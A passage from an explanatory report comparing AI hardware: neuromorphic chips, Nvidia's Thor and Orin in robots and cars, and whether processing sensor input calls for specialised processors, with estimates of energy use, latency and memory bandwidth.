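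Other comparisons are less favourable to neuromorphic chips. *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026) tested a form of sparse coding, a method that Raina and colleagues ran on a GPU in 2009. Loihi 2 used less dynamic energy, but the GPU was generally much faster. For a network that detects faults in metal 3D printing, *Neuromorphic computing for anomaly detection in a laser powder bed fusion process* (2025) estimated 0.6 microjoules per result on a GPU, 0.8 on Loihi and 22 on SpiNNaker2, another neuromorphic chip. These figures were calculated from the energy of each basic operation rather than measured, and they probably favour the GPU because they leave out its idle power.

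Intel provides Loihi 2 mainly to researchers, while smaller companies such as BrainChip and SynSense sell low-power neuromorphic chips for sensors. No leading developer has disclosed training a large language model on neuromorphic chips. The tests support using these chips for small jobs that run all the time, such as listening for faults, but don't show that a much larger general-purpose model would benefit from them.

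### A robot from sensor to decision

Boston Dynamics uses Nvidia's vision software in its robots, and Nvidia lists the company among those building on Thor. In a robot that follows Nvidia's design, the image signal processor turns raw camera data into pictures. The compositor, optical flow accelerator and vision accelerator then work out distances. Of these four blocks, only the vision accelerator can run a developer's own programs.

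The GPU recognises objects and runs a vision-language-action model, which takes in pictures and an instruction, such as "put the box on the shelf", and produces a plan or a series of movements. Control software then turns this output into motor commands. Much of that software can run on the CPU, under an operating system that guarantees quick responses. Agility Robotics says that its Digit robot also uses deep learning to control its whole body, so part of this last step may need the GPU.

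Pathak notes that a robot can take longer over planning and language than over controlling its movements. In one of Nvidia's tests, Thor ran a vision-language model and a language model, each with 3 billion parameters, for 16 simultaneous requests. Both began to answer in under 200 milliseconds, which is fast enough to choose which box to pick up but too slow to recover from a stumble.

Nvidia's *Deploy Agentic Ready AI at the Edge with Memory Efficiency* explains that perception, planning, control and safety programs often share one chip and can delay each other. Instead of using a separate chip for each deadline, developers can divide the GPU in Nvidia's Thor into two isolated parts, each with its own memory bandwidth. This protects the urgent work without the cost of designing a specialised chip for it.

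Robot makers can buy these fixed circuits off the shelf. Nvidia's Thor developer kit includes them and cost $3,499 at launch, according to the company. Buyers do not have to decide whether the optical flow accelerator is worth its design cost, because Nvidia has spread that cost over its robot and car customers.

### A car from sensor to decision

The Mercedes-Benz CLA, which went on sale in 2025, can have ten cameras, five radars and twelve ultrasonic sensors for its driver-assistance system, which runs on Nvidia's Orin, the generation before Thor. In Orin too, an image signal processor prepares the camera images. According to Nvidia's overview of the chip, the vision accelerator handles conventional image processing, the deep learning accelerators (DLAs) run neural networks, and the GPU does any work that can be split into parallel pieces. The DLAs provide 87 trillion of the chip's 254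 trillion 8-bit operations a second.

The neural networks identify lanes, vehicles and pedestrians, and help to plan the car's path. Twelve ordinary CPU cores run the surrounding software. Orin also has four pairs of small safety processors. Both processors in a pair perform the same calculation, so a difference in their results reveals a fault. Mercedes may divide the networks between the GPU and the DLAs in its own way, but about a third of the chip's capacity for running them is in the DLAs, which can do little else.

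A car maker that moves to Thor will run all of those networks on the GPU. Fixed circuits will still handle the steps nearest the sensors, but the steps nearest the decision will run on a more programmable processor than before.

### Whether sensors change the main processor

Bostrom wrote in 1998 that video cameras, microphones and touch sensors could already supply the rich sensory input a machine would need to learn as the brain does. Robot limbs and a speaker would let the machine act. He expected finding the right initial structure for the network to be much harder than supplying sensory input. He did not discuss what this meant for the choice of processor, but if ordinary devices can supply the input, sensors give developers little reason to change the chip that runs the model.

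In *The Why, What and How of Artificial General Intelligence Chip Development*, James (2020) imagined a robot footballer, an autonomous machine that has to decide quickly, move nimbly and use little energy. He argued that building such machines from existing low-power AI chips would require complex connecting electronics and a great deal of computing capacity. He proposed instead a chip with separate cores for sensing, motion, learning and decisions. The sensory core would handle sight, speech, touch, smell, taste and balance. Another core would adjust the sensors while the system learned, for example by changing a camera's zoom or direction.

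His design implies that engineers should develop sensing and computing together, though he does not say so outright. He gives no measurements or cost estimates, and much of his argument relies on comparisons with the brain. For example, he suggests that a single learning method might not be enough for all the brain's different abilities.

Language models have since provided a partial test of both views. A typical model cuts a picture of 336 by 336 pixels into 576 squares of 14 by 14 pixels, each containing 588 colour values. It multiplies each square's values by a matrix to get a list of numbers like those that represent a word. It can treat short slices of sound in a similar way. The model then processes pictures, sounds and words with the same matrix arithmetic. In 2023, Google trained the first Gemini models on text, images, sound and video together, using TPUs it had not designed for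 any particular sense.

The additional computation is also modest. Gemini 1.5 normally sampled one frame of video a second and used 258 tokens for it, plus 32 for each second of sound. Processing those 290 tokens in a model with 70 billion parameters would take about 41 trillion operations, or 2% of what an H100 can do in a second with 8-bit numbers. Bostrom was right in the case of models in data centres. James's doubt about a single learning method also looks weaker, since backpropagation trains these models on all three kinds of input.

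However, one frame a second is too slow for a footballer. OpenAI reported in 2024 that its GPT-4o model took 320 milliseconds on average to respond to speech. A ball moving at 10 metres a second travels 3.2 metres in that time. James was right that a machine acting in the world has requirements that a chatbot does not. So far, engineers have met them by putting a smaller GPU inside the robot and surrounding it with fixed circuits, a much less radical change than he proposed.

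Limited memory bandwidth could still push robots towards a more specialised main chip. Thor's bandwidth is 273 gigabytes a second, a twelfth of an H100's, although Pathak calls it "on par with modern data center accelerators". In 20 milliseconds, Thor can read about 5.5 gigabytes, enough for 11 billion parameters at four bits each, so a robot that needs a new decision that often cannot read a larger model in full each time. A hard-wired chip like the one from Taalas would avoid this limit, but updating the model would mean replacing the chip. Developers can also use a small model for quick reactions and a larger one for slower planning, as Nvidia's design for humanoid robots allows.

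These limits apply to running a model, and developers can train it on other hardware. Agility Robotics trains Digit in simulation with Nvidia's Isaac Lab software, which runs on GPUs. Even if human-level AI has to include physical work, as Dettmers believes, its developers could train it on the data-centre chips used for language models and use different hardware only in the robot.
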